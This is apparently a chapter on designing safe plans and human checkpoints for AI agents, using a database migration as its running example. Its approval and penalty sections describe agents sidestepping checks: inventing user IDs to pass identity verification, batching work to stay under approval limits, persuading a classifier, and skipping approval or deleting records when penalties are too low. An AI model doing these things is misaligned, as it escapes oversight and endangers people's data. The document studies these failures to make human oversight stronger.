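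For the first time, the rules make the agent take a backup, though no rule explicitly requires one. If the conversion works, the route takes 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 minutes, compared with 6 before. This uses the earlier times and assumes that locking and converting together take four minutes, as the old migrate action did.

Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, write the same computation as a formula. Let V(s) be 1 if s is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Then V(s) = 1 for every forbidden state, and for every other state

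V(s) = min over actions a of (max over possible next states s′ of V(s′)).

The formula takes the minimum over actions because the agent can choose the safest one, and the maximum over outcomes because the agent can't choose the outcome and has to allow for the worst. The planner starts all values at 0 except those of the forbidden states, then applies the formula until the values stop changing.

The method marks every unsafe state. If a state remains unmarked at the end, it has an action whose possible outcomes are all unmarked, and each of those states has such an action too. An agent that always chooses these actions never reaches a marked state, so the original state is safe. This argument requires every state to have at least one action, which is why Schmalz and Jain let the agent stay in a goal state or another final state indefinitely.

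### Why deleting the listed states is not enough

In the first version of the migration, the planner deleted X from the graph. That was enough because each action had only one possible outcome and the planner worked out the whole plan before the agent moved. A complete route to the goal that avoids X is safe if every step does what the model predicts. Finding other unsafe states can still save time. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that learns during the search which states inevitably lead to a forbidden one. It often did better than a planner that discards only the forbidden states.

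When the outcome of the conversion is uncertain, deleting X from the graph is dangerous. If the planner removes the node and the arrows into it, the arrow from L to M remains, and the graph shows a conversion that always works. The planner then produces a plan to lock the tables, convert the data and close the task without a backup. This plan never enters X in the graph, but it may in reality. The planner can fix this by removing the whole convert action, because one of its outcomes is forbidden. But an agent that chooses its actions one at a time may still enter L, which isn't on the list, and have no permitted action left.

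*Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as a decision in a safe state that may lead to an unsafe one. In the migration, the fault is locking the tables without a backup, rather than any later failure of the conversion, because until it locked them the agent could still have been sure of keeping the records. The paper contrasts a driver who accelerates towards a wall, which is an avoidable error, with one whose car is hit by another object and who may have had no safe choice.

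One of the backward computation's two practical limits is the size of the graph. The running time grows only in proportion to the number of arrows, but the graph can be enormous. In Schmalz and Jain's experiments, the computation ran out of memory while listing the forbidden states. Their faster method starts from the agent's current state with a proposed policy, checks where that policy may lead, and changes the policy only where it reaches an unsafe state. This method solved almost all of their test problems within a second, including some with 80 variables.

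The other limit is that "may" ignores how likely an outcome is. Nau points out in *Lecture slides for Automated Planning* that a model without probabilities is useful when nobody has accurate ones. But such a model treats a one-in-a-million failure the same as a likely one. If the modeller adds "the data centre burns down, along with every backup" as a possible outcome of every action, even taking a backup may lead to X, so the planner also marks S. Someone has to decide which failures to include, and the set of safe states depends on that decision.

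### Dead ends

A dead end is a state from which the agent can't reach the goal by permitted actions. Every unsafe state is a dead end unless the goal has already been reached there, because each of its actions may lead to another unsafe state and is therefore forbidden. A safe state can also be a dead end. Suppose the agent can stop in L and leave the tables locked. The planner would then no longer mark L as unsafe, since stopping avoids X forever. The records would be intact, but customers couldn't use them, and the agent could reach the goal only through a conversion that the rules forbid.

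A planner can find dead ends by working backwards from the goal instead of from the disasters. It marks the goal, then marks every state with a permitted action that can lead to a marked state, and repeats the second step until there are no new states to mark. Any state left unmarked is a dead end.

Agents that have to act quickly can't always do this. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) studies planners that must choose each action within a fixed time, so they can examine only a small part of the graph. Its example of a dead end is a robot moving towards an obstacle too fast to stop. In one test, an agent had to cross a 50-by-50 grid full of moving obstacles. A standard planner often led the agent into collisions, even when the planner could examine 1,000 states before each decision.

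Proving that a state is unsafe may be impractical under such time limits, so Cserna and colleagues try to prove that states are safe instead. The user names some states known to be safe, such as sheltered cells in the grid or, for a vehicle, standing still. The agent prefers actions that leave it with a known path to one of these states. This keeps the agent safe under certain conditions, including that one of these states is always close enough for the planner to find. However, an agent that can't see far may stay in a safe state and never reach the goal.

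The same approach suits a database agent without a complete graph. The good state can be "a backup exists". The agent knows no way to reach that state from L, so it shouldn't lock the tables before making the backup.

### When no permitted plan remains

Suppose the backup system is down. In S, the agent can only lock the tables or drop the data, and both lead to marked states. If it can also wait, S is safe, but no permitted plan reaches the goal. The task is then over-constrained, and the agent can refuse it, ask someone, or relax a rule.

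Weld and Etzioni prescribe refusal when the agent can't reach its goal without breaking a dont-disturb rule. Refusal is predictable, and nobody can talk the agent out of it by stressing how important the task is. But stopping can sometimes do harm. In S, the customers can keep using the old format, but in L, an agent that refuses to continue leaves them with locked tables. The planner should therefore check for a permitted plan before the first action, and again before any action that the agent can't reverse.

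Asking is useful because a person may know something the graph lacks. "No permitted plan" means only that none exists in the model, and a database administrator might be able to repair the backup system or export the records by hand. The person may also decide that the rule doesn't fit the case, a decision the company may not want to leave to the agent. But the task has to wait for an answer.

Relaxing the least serious rule keeps the agent working, which matters most when waiting does harm or small conflicts are common. *SuReNav* (Koh, Jung et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that finds a park path blocked. The robot is supposed to stay off the lawn, but crossing a corner of it may be better than a long detour. The planner never routes the robot through areas that hard rules forbid. It assigns a penalty to each area under a softer rule and looks for a route that keeps both the distance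 and the penalties low.

It is hard to decide which rule is least serious. Koh and colleagues object to fixed priorities because the same act can be reasonable in one place and reckless in another. For example, a robot may need to cross a road to follow the pavement, but stepping into traffic to save a few metres would be reckless. They therefore train their system on routes that people chose in similar situations, and it matched human routes better than the four methods they compared it with. With learned priorities, however, a company has no written record of which rules the agent will break, or when.

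A workable compromise is to let the agent relax only rules that the company has marked as soft in advance. The migration might have a soft rule against working during business hours, which the agent could relax if the old system were about to fail. Relaxing that rule wouldn't help when the backup system is down, though, because the rule blocking the agent protects the customers' records. In that case the agent should ask, and it can wait for the answer because the records are still intact in S.

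## Placing human checkpoints

So far the agent has had to ask a person only when the backup system was down and no permitted plan was left. Most companies want a person involved earlier. A human checkpoint is a point where the agent must stop until a person approves or refuses. The seven-state migration graph has two, H1 before the data changes and H2 afterwards. No rule yet requires the agent to visit either, and the lowest-cost plan that avoids X, S–M–G, skips both.

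### Three rules that sound alike

"A person has to approve the migration" could mean any of these rules:

- Approval somewhere: the plan passes a human checkpoint at some point between the start and the goal.
- Approval before an action: whenever the agent takes a particular action, a person has approved it earlier in the plan. The rule makes that action a guarded action.
- Approval under a condition: the agent needs approval before the action only in certain states, such as those with no backup.

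If aᵢ is the action that the agent takes in state sᵢ₋₁, a the guarded action and φ the condition, the conditional rule is

for every i with aᵢ = a and φ true in sᵢ₋₁, there is some j < i such that "a person has approved a" is true in sⱼ.

Leaving out φ gives the rule for approval before an action. A rule that requires approval somewhere in the plan is met if the plan reaches a checkpoint at any step, regardless of what comes before or after it.

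A planner gives a different answer for each rule:

| Rule | Cheapest plan with X forbidden | Cheapest plan with X allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval somewhere | S–M–H2–G, 10 minutes | S–M–H2–G, 10 minutes |
| Approval before migrating | S–B–H1–M–G, 14 minutes | S–X–G, 3 minutes |
| Approval before migrating, unless a backup exists | S–B–M–G, 9 minutes | S–X–G, 3 minutes |

If the rule only requires approval somewhere in the plan, the agent migrates the data (4 minutes), asks for sign-off at H2 (5) and closes the task (1). By the time it asks, the live data has changed and the agent has taken no backup, so a reviewer who finds the data corrupted can refuse to sign but can't recover the old records. The planner chooses H2 because either checkpoint satisfies the rule, and the fastest plan through H2 takes 10 minutes, compared with 14 through H1.

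Requiring approval before M puts the human checkpoint in the right place. The agent takes a backup (3), gets approval (5), migrates (4) and closes the task (2). It takes the backup only because the graph has no other route to H1. If the graph had an edge from S to H1, the same rule would allow an approved migration without a backup. A company that also wants the final inspection can require both checkpoints, for a total of 18 minutes.

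The last column of the table shows why the ban on X still matters. A checkpoint covers only the action it is set for. Dropping the data and creating empty tables doesn't count as migrating, so the three-minute plan that destroys every record needs no approval. Requiring approval somewhere in the plan does exclude it, but only because the graph happens to have no checkpoint between X and G.

One remedy is to attach the checkpoint to an effect instead of an action. Migrating and dropping the data both make the fact old-data-live false, so the company can require approval before any action that makes it false. As with a forbidden state, this works only if the model describes each action's effects correctly.

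Conditional rules save people's time, and the one in the table is fairly sensible because a backup makes a failed migration much less serious. But the planner can choose a plan that avoids the need for approval. Here it does so by taking a backup, which is what the company wanted. If the agent instead needs approval to migrate more than 10,000 records in one batch, a planner that can choose the batch size may migrate 10,000 at a time and never need approval. The limit should apply to the total over the whole task, so the state has to include a running total.

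### What an approval covers

Suppose the company adopts the rule about old-data-live and records approval as a single yes/no fact, "approved". In the more detailed model, built from facts, the agent can take a backup (3 minutes), get approval (5), drop the live data (1) and create empty tables (2). This takes 11 minutes, three fewer than the approved migration. The plan never enters X, because a backup exists, and it includes a person's approval, although that person thought they were approving the migration.

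The same confusion occurs in practice. Anthropic built a language-model classifier to approve or block the actions of Claude Code, its agent for writing and running software, in place of the user. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated a real sign of consent as covering the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

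An approval therefore has to specify what it permits. For H1, the record might look like this:

| Part of the approval | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | migrate |
| Parameters | the orders database, using version 7 of the script |
| State it relies on | a backup from 10:02 exists and has passed a test restore |
| Expiry | 10:32, or after one use |
| Approver | a database administrator who did not write the script |

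The parameters matter because an agent can change them after the person has answered. If it edits the script to fix a small error, the person has approved a different script from the one that will run. Similarly, the American quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B) require the organisations that approved a procedure to review and approve changes to it, unless the plant's applicant designates another organisation. A program can enforce this for a script by storing a fingerprint of the approved file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and comparing it with the current file's fingerprint just before the migration.

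The approval record should list only the facts that the reviewer relied on. Tying the approval to the exact state would be too strict, because customers place orders all the time and the state at 10:10 is never exactly the same as at 10:05. In the planner's model, any action that makes a listed fact false also makes "approved" false. Somebody other than the agent could also make a listed fact false, for example by deleting the backup, so the agent has to check the facts again immediately before it migrates.

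Expiry deals with gradual changes, such as the backup going out of date while the agent waits. The company can base the time limit on how much work it is willing to lose, here half an hour. A shorter limit reduces the possible loss but makes the agent more likely to need to ask again. The one-use limit stops an approval for one database from covering the next nine.

The agent must also be unable to write the approval record. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models as customer-service agents for a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The agents had to verify a customer's identity before changing anything, and to present a summary and get explicit confirmation before an irreversible transaction. They often got past the identity check by inventing a user ID. A planner that sets "approved" to true because the agent reports an approval has the same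 weakness, so that value should come from the system where the person responds.

Delegation can also make an action look approved even if no person asked for it. Anthropic notes that when one agent gives part of its work to a second, the instruction appears where a user's request normally would, so everything the second agent does looks fully authorised. Anthropic's classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while the classifier can still compare the task with what the user wrote.

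### Separation of duties

The person who wrote a migration script is a poor choice to approve it, because they will probably overlook the same problems they overlooked when writing it. Separation of duties requires different people to carry out certain steps. It protects against dishonesty as well as error, because no one can complete the whole process alone.

Such rules can make a task impossible to finish. Suppose that three different people must write the script, approve it and sign off on the result, and that the company has given out permissions as follows:

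| Step | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Write the script | Ines or Tom |
| Approve the migration at H1 | Ines or Ravi |
| Sign off on the data at H2 | Ines |

Only one of the 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 ways to fill the steps uses three different people: Tom writes, Ravi approves and Ines signs off. But Ines is also allowed to write the script. If she writes it on Monday, Ravi approves it and the agent migrates the data, nobody is then allowed to sign off. The agent has reached a dead end after changing the live data, even though every step was allowed.

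The workflow satisfiability problem is to decide whether authorised people can carry out every step without breaking such rules. The planner should solve it before the first step and again whenever somebody takes a step or becomes unavailable. If Ravi goes on holiday before the approval, the task can't be finished under these rules, and it is better to learn this while the old data is still live.

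How hard the problem is depends on the rules. If every step needs a different person, an assignment exists exactly when, for every group of k steps, at least k people are allowed to do one or more of them. With Ravi away, only Ines may do the two steps of approval and sign-off, so no assignment exists. When one does exist, standard matching algorithms find it quickly, even for large companies.

If the rules require different people for only some pairs of steps, assigning people becomes much harder in general. The problem then includes map colouring, in which neighbouring countries must have different colours, with steps as countries, people as colours and separation rules as borders. No known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Trying every combination is impractical, since 20 people and 10 steps allow 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion, assignments. But a typical agent task has only a few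 human steps, so a program can check the possible assignments almost instantly.

### Hold points and two-person checks

In the nuclear rules, Criterion X of Appendix B is similar to H1. It covers mandatory inspection hold points, where a designated representative must witness or inspect the work and "beyond which work shall not proceed" without that representative's consent. If a project has hold points, the appropriate documents must identify each one, though the criterion doesn't specify where they should go. An agent's checkpoints should likewise be in its task graph before it starts, because an agent that decides for itself when to stop may not stop at all.

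Builders use hold points in concrete work because the steel bars inside are hard to inspect once workers have poured the concrete. Under a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspection procedure, inspectors verify that procedures for concrete construction provide for controlling hold points.

Several other parts of Appendix B carry over to agents. Inspectors must not be the people who did the work, a rule known as separation of duties. Stamps, tags or other markings must show which items have passed inspection, so that nobody skips an inspection by accident. The fact "approved" serves the same purpose in a planner's state. Records must include the inspector's name, the result and any action taken on deficiencies. The people responsible for quality also need enough independence from cost and schedule. A company can easily break this condition by having the manager who must meet the deadline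 approve the migration.

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the organisation using the system may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In planning terms, this is a conditional approval rule that requires two approvals instead of one.

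The two-person rule is weaker than separation of duties. The recital that explains it, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows the system's operator to be one of the two people, so an operator who gets a match can also help confirm it.

The rule doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), published that July, amended the Act. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the high-risk systems in Annex III, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these include biometric systems. Article 14(5) never covered ordinary database migrations, so a company that wants two approvals for a migration has to write its own rule.

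### Where to put a checkpoint

If checkpoints are placed by irreversibility, the agent asks a human before any action it can't undo. A planner can test for this by searching for a way back to the state before the action. Requiring a return to that exact state flags far too many actions. Even taking a backup counts as irreversible, because no action in the migration model deletes one. The company should test only the facts it cares about, such as whether the agent could get the customers' records back into the live database. The model also needs an action for restoring a backup, because otherwise the test rates a migration with a good backup as no safer than one without.

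Claude Code's automatic mode sorts actions partly in this way. According to Anthropic, the agent can read and search files freely because doing so changes nothing. It can also edit files inside the project because developers can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, go to the classifier.

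Irreversibility is a poor guide to how much an action matters. Deleting a scratch file may be permanent but harmless, and an hour's outage at a shop can be very expensive even though it is fully reversible. Placing checkpoints by possible harm requires estimating the damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a scale that Anthropic used to grade sessions afterwards. A fully reversible change on the user's own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A company could score actions on a similar scale before they run and require human approval for any that score 7 or higher.

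The need for a checkpoint can depend on who would be harmed as well as how large the harm would be. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* relies on the classifier for all his own coding but goes back to approving each action himself when the agent's work affects other teams. The weakness of this whole approach is that somebody has to foresee the harm. An agent that mistakes a shared database for a private test copy will give deleting it a very low harm score.

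That mistake also defeats checkpoints based on uncertainty, where the agent asks only when it isn't sure. Asking when unsure is useful for vague instructions. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A question would have settled which job the user meant. But an agent that has mistaken a shared database for a test copy doesn't feel unsure, so it won't ask, and the same is true of an agent following instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. An agent can ask at extra points when it is unsure, but being sure shouldn't let it skip a checkpoint that the company requires for other reasons.

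Checkpoints at fixed intervals, such as every ten minutes or every fifty actions, require no judgement about any particular action. They can reveal gradual problems, such as an agent spending an hour on the wrong task, but they give little protection against a single bad action. S–M–G takes six minutes, so the agent would finish the unapproved migration before a ten-minute check.

For the migration, irreversibility and possible harm are both reasons to put a checkpoint at H1, just before the old data stops being live. A refusal there loses only the time already spent, and the customers can keep using the old format. The planner still has to allow for a refusal or no answer at all. H2 is also useful because it can reveal damage that nobody could have seen in the script, but it can't replace H1.

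### How often reviewers catch mistakes

The graph assumes that a person at a checkpoint will notice a bad proposal. The catch rate is the share of bad proposals that a reviewer refuses or corrects. The evidence on this rate from coding agents is discouraging.

In the study that Anthropic published in August 2026, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that it was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and approved or refused its requests. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. (Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved.) The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

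Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, in which someone who has approved many harmless requests stops reading new ones. But testers who got through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start, so fatigue may not explain the whole drop.

These figures warrant some caution because Anthropic published them to support making the classifier the default, and the testers weren't protecting their own work. A database administrator responsible for the only copy of a company's orders might well read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands weren't subtle.

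Anthropic also had a language model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier decided. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and flagged sessions aren't typical. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment, though the results agree.

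A related problem is automation bias, which Article 14 of the AI Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. The article requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency. The bias may get worse as agents improve. Gopalakrishnan (2022), in *Incorporating Human Cognitive Limitations Into Sequential Decision Making*, connects this with the "paradox of automation", in which better automation can demand more of the people kept as a fail-safe, whose memory and reasoning are as limited as before. If an agent makes one serious mistake in a thousand requests instead of one in twenty, its reviewer must read far more harmless requests before reaching a serious mistake.

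### What an approval rate can show

Agent developers tend to publish approval figures because approvals are easy to count. Anthropic reported in its earlier article on building the classifier that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. By August 2026, its figure was 97%. Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, but acknowledges that most requests are probably safe.

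The rate alone can't establish that. Let b be the share of requests that are bad, c the catch rate, and f the share of good requests that the reviewer refuses by mistake. Then

approval rate = 1 − b·c − (1 − b)·f.

For simplicity, these examples assume that f is zero. If 3% of requests are bad and the reviewer catches every one, the approval rate is 97%. If 22% are bad and the reviewer catches 13.6% of them, the approval rate is also 97%. If 1% are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, more than Claude Code's users do. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of the catch rate unless the number of bad requests is also known. The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment are much better evidence because the number of bad requests was known.

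Users' settings are a better indication of how much they review than their approvals are. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as the Python interpreter, which can do nearly anything a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. People who do this have stopped reviewing, but that doesn't lower the approval rate, which counts only the requests users answer.

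### Raising the catch rate

The clearest way to improve checkpoints is to have fewer of them. Testers caught 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only 5% later, which suggests that each unnecessary request makes the necessary ones less effective. Cutting the number of requests isn't enough, though, because testers missed most dangerous commands even early on.

It may help to ask a person to approve a whole plan instead of one command at a time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, against 3% of individual requests. People can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but it does show that they are willing to reject plans. For the migration, a reviewer at H1 could see the entire plan with its parameters, and the approval would cover only those actions. A plan can look fine while one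 of its commands is wrong, so something still has to compare each command with what the person approved.

A program can do that comparison and screen out obvious mistakes before a person sees them. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, and 110 got past both. Having the same testers review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A specialist who sees a few selected requests might raise it more, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and migrating a live database is one of those.

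Adding a second reviewer of the same kind is of limited help. If each independently catches 13.6% of bad proposals, together they catch 1 − 0.864² = 25%. The real figure would probably be lower, because a command that misleads one person is likely to mislead another. If the second reviewer can see that the first has approved, they may not look closely. Article 14(5) requires the two people to verify a match separately, which avoids only the last problem.

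Reviewers also need the right information. Anthropic improved its classifier by showing it what would be lost before any command that could discard unsaved work. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. The company removed the messages so that the agent couldn't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. These results come from a classifier, so they don't prove that people would benefit, but the same approach is easy to try with a human reviewer. At H1, the screen could show the number of records the script will change, the age of the backup and the result of a test restore, and reveal the agent's explanation only after the reviewer has looked at those.

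A company can test whether its human checkpoints work by planting bad proposals. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper on the AI Act, describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight is effective. A checklist can confirm that H1 exists and that a qualified person reviews proposals there. To estimate the catch rate, the company has to occasionally send that person a migration script that would lose data, with safeguards to ensure that it can't run, and record whether they refuse it.

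## Setting the costs

So far the company has used the minutes in the migration graph only to rank plans that the rules already permit, so rough figures were good enough. Accuracy matters more if the company also uses them to enforce the rules, by assigning a forbidden step a very high number of minutes instead of removing it, or to decide whether a human review is worth the time.

### Choosing a unit

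The planner needs one number per edge, so somebody has to convert time, money, the risk of damage and the attention of reviewers into a single unit. The usual method is a weighted sum:

cost(a) = w₁ · time(a) + w₂ · money(a) + w₃ · risk(a) + w₄ · attention(a).

Each weight sets how much one kind of cost counts relative to another. If the company decides that a minute of an administrator's attention is worth three minutes of the agent's time, the approval at H1 costs 15 instead of 5, and the approved migration costs 24 instead of 14.

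Self-driving cars show how hard it is to choose these weights. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues list things that make a drive better or worse, including travel time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the car and the passengers' experience. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians would weigh these differently. The paper explores using money as the common unit. That would help with a migration too, because a company usually knows what an hour of staff time costs, though it has no set price for lost customer trust. Knox and colleagues also warn against leaving an outcome out or counting it twice. For example, a company would count the cost of the approval twice if it added both the administrator's time and the salary paid for that time.

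One way to test a set of weights is to find an indifference point, where two options have the same weighted sum, and ask whether people would also rate them as equally good. Suppose the company sets the cost of losing all its records at 10,000 minutes. A planner that minimises the average cost will then accept a 0.1% chance of losing everything to save anything over ten minutes. If that seems reckless, the figure is too low. Knox and colleagues applied this test to published reward functions for driving (a reward is a cost with the sign reversed). Even with the most risk-averse of these, a planner would accept crashing about 2,000 times as often as drunk teenage drivers do.

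### Turning rules into penalties

Now suppose the company replaces its two hard constraints with penalties. Let p be the penalty for migrating without prior approval, and q the penalty for entering X. Three plans matter, and the last two columns of the table use p = 20 and q = 30:

| Plan | Cost | Review takes 5 minutes | Review takes 50 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved: S–B–H1–M–G | 9 + review time | 14 | 59 |
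| Unapproved: S–M–G | 6 + p | 26 | 26 |
| Destructive: S–X–G | 3 + q | 33 | 33 |

With a five-minute review, the agent complies only if 14 is less than both 6 + p and 3 + q, so p must exceed 8 and q must exceed 11. Penalties of 20 and 30 seem more than large enough.

Then the reviewer has a busy day and takes 50 minutes to answer. The approved plan now costs 59, so p must exceed 53 and q must exceed 56. With the old penalties, the agent migrates without approval. If the company had raised only p, to 60, the cheapest plan would be to delete the customers' records. For a review of r minutes, the thresholds are

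p > r + 3 and q > r + 6.

A penalty that is safe today can therefore fail tomorrow because someone is in a long meeting, even though the migration is no less dangerous.

The obvious response is to make the penalties very large, and some theory supports this. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that, when every action has a certain outcome, some finite penalty always makes the best behaviour safe wherever safety is still possible. Any larger penalty also works. But they add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. It is easy to compute in the migration only because we already know the cost of the lowest-cost compliant plan, and finding that plan means solving the constrained problem first.

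*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a formula for agents that learn from rewards. Suppose that each step earns between r_min and r_max, that disaster follows an unsafe action within H steps, and that the agent loses C at every step after the disaster. The agent multiplies rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step they lie in the future. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max per step until the disaster, while a safe one can earn at least r_min per step forever. Comparing the two sums shows that the safe action always scores higher if

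C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

For example, with r_max = 0, r_min = −1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed about 1.1 if disaster follows within H = 10 steps. If it can take H = 100 steps, C must exceed about 2.7, because discounting shrinks later penalties. Setting C this way still requires knowing H.

Very large penalties also cause numerical problems and poor exploration in agents that learn, according to Massiani and colleagues. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, adds that such agents can become overly cautious.

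The shape of the penalty matters as well as its size. Suppose the rule allows ten minutes of downtime, each extra minute saves k minutes of work, and the penalty for x extra minutes is ρx². The penalty minus the time saved, ρx² − kx, is lowest at x = k/(2ρ). A larger ρ makes the overrun shorter, but no finite ρ makes it zero. *CSPO* notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constrained problem only as the coefficient goes to infinity. A penalty of ρx, without the square, removes the overrun as soon as ρ exceeds k.

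A penalty that works for one task may not work for the next. If a larger database takes 60 minutes to back up instead of 3, the approved plan costs 71 and p must exceed 65. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, raise the same objection to penalty coefficients in neural network training. They also object that penalties make rules easy to weaken without anyone noticing. Lowering p from 60 to 20 looks like tuning the system, whereas deleting the line "get approval before migrating" is visibly a change of policy. They do not object to penalties for soft preferences, such as avoiding business hours.

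### Constraints, rankings and risk budgets

A finite penalty has four common alternatives. Let C(π) be the cost of a plan π and V(π) the number of times π breaks a rule.

A hard constraint gives the problem

minimise C(π) subject to V(π) = 0.

The planner returns the approved migration whether the review takes five minutes or five days. But even a trivial rule can leave it with no permitted plan.

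An infinite cost keeps everything in one sum:

minimise C(π) + ∞ · V(π), where ∞ · 0 counts as 0.

An infinite cost stopped the Electric Elves assistants from rescheduling the same meeting a fourth time. If a compliant plan exists, an infinite cost has the same result as a hard constraint. If none exists, every plan has an infinite cost, and a carelessly written planner may return any of them, including a destructive one. Uncertainty makes this worse, because even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite cost makes a plan's average cost infinite. Programmers often use a huge number instead, but that is a finite penalty, and rounding can erase the smaller costs added to it. In the usual number format, adding 3 or 6 to 10¹⁷ gives exactly 10¹⁷.

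The company can also rank its objectives in strict order, so that a lower one matters only when the higher ones are tied. Let V_X count entries into X and V_A count migrations without approval. The planner minimises

(V_X(π), V_A(π), C(π)),

comparing the first numbers, then the second if those are equal, then the third. This always picks the least bad plan, which can be a drawback. If the backup system is down, the agent can't reach H1 in the graph. The unapproved migration scores (0, 1, 6) and the destructive plan scores (1, 0, 3), so the agent migrates without asking anybody, when the company would probably prefer it to stop. Strict ranking is also extreme when the top objective is a probability. It would have the agent spend a week on reducing a risk from 0.0101% to 0.0100%.

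A risk budget sets a limit Δ on the total chance of entering a forbidden state:

minimise the expected value of C(π) subject to P(π enters a forbidden state) ≤ Δ.

This suits tasks in which every plan carries some risk, though finding the best plan takes a more elaborate search. Somebody has to supply the probabilities and choose Δ, and the planner will use the whole risk budget if that saves time. Budgets for single tasks can also add up to a total risk nobody would have approved. With a 1% risk on each of 100 independent migrations, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

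It might seem that a well-chosen price on risk would do the same job as a budget. Sometimes no price does. Leave the approval rule aside for a moment, and suppose the three ways to migrate carry these risks of a long outage:

| Plan | Minutes | Risk | Cost at λ minutes per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| S–M–G | 6 | 5% | 6 + 5λ |
| S–B–M–G | 9 | 4% | 9 + 4λ |
| S–B–H1–M–G | 14 | 1% | 14 + λ |

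With a budget of 4%, the best plan is S–B–M–G, but no coefficient λ selects it, because λ would have to be above 3 to beat S–M–G and below 5/3 to beat the approved plan. When λ is below 2, the planner picks S–M–G, which breaks the budget. When λ is above 2, it picks the approved plan, which takes five minutes longer than necessary. *Vulcan* (2018), which presents a planning algorithm for risk limits, has a similar example with a single choice among several actions. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same for a problem with a continuous range of solutions, where every coefficient pushes the answer to one end of the range. Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can be slow. In another of their examples, it took seven training runs to find the coefficient that would shrink a neural network to half its size, while a constrained method can do it in one.

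### When an optional review is worth its cost

Hard constraints are the safest choice for approvals the company requires. A cost calculation is reasonable for optional reviews, such as asking a colleague to look over a script that changes only a test database. The Electric Elves paper by Scerri and colleagues attributes a general version of this calculation to Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in which the agent hands over a decision when the expected result is better than if it decides alone.

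Let e be the probability that the agent's proposal contains a serious error, L the loss if the agent carries it out, c the reviewer's catch rate and r the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is eL. With one, the company pays r and still loses L whenever the reviewer misses an error, so the expected cost is r + e(1 − c)L. The review pays if

r + e(1 − c)L < eL, which simplifies to e · c · L > r.

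Suppose that 2% of proposals contain a serious error, an error takes 600 minutes to fix, and a review takes 5 minutes. If the reviewer catches 70% of these errors, a review saves 0.02 × 0.7 × 600 = 8.4 minutes on average, so the agent should ask for one. At a catch rate of 20%, it saves only 2.4 minutes, so the agent shouldn't ask. The break-even catch rate is 5/12, or about 42%, far above the 13.6% that Anthropic measured among its paid testers. If a review takes 50 minutes, the agent shouldn't ask even a perfect reviewer, who would save only 12 minutes on average.

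The formula omits the harm from false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly refuses 5% of good proposals and each refusal wastes an hour, the average loss is 0.98 × 0.05 × 60 = 2.9 minutes per review, which reduces the 8.4 minutes to 5.5.

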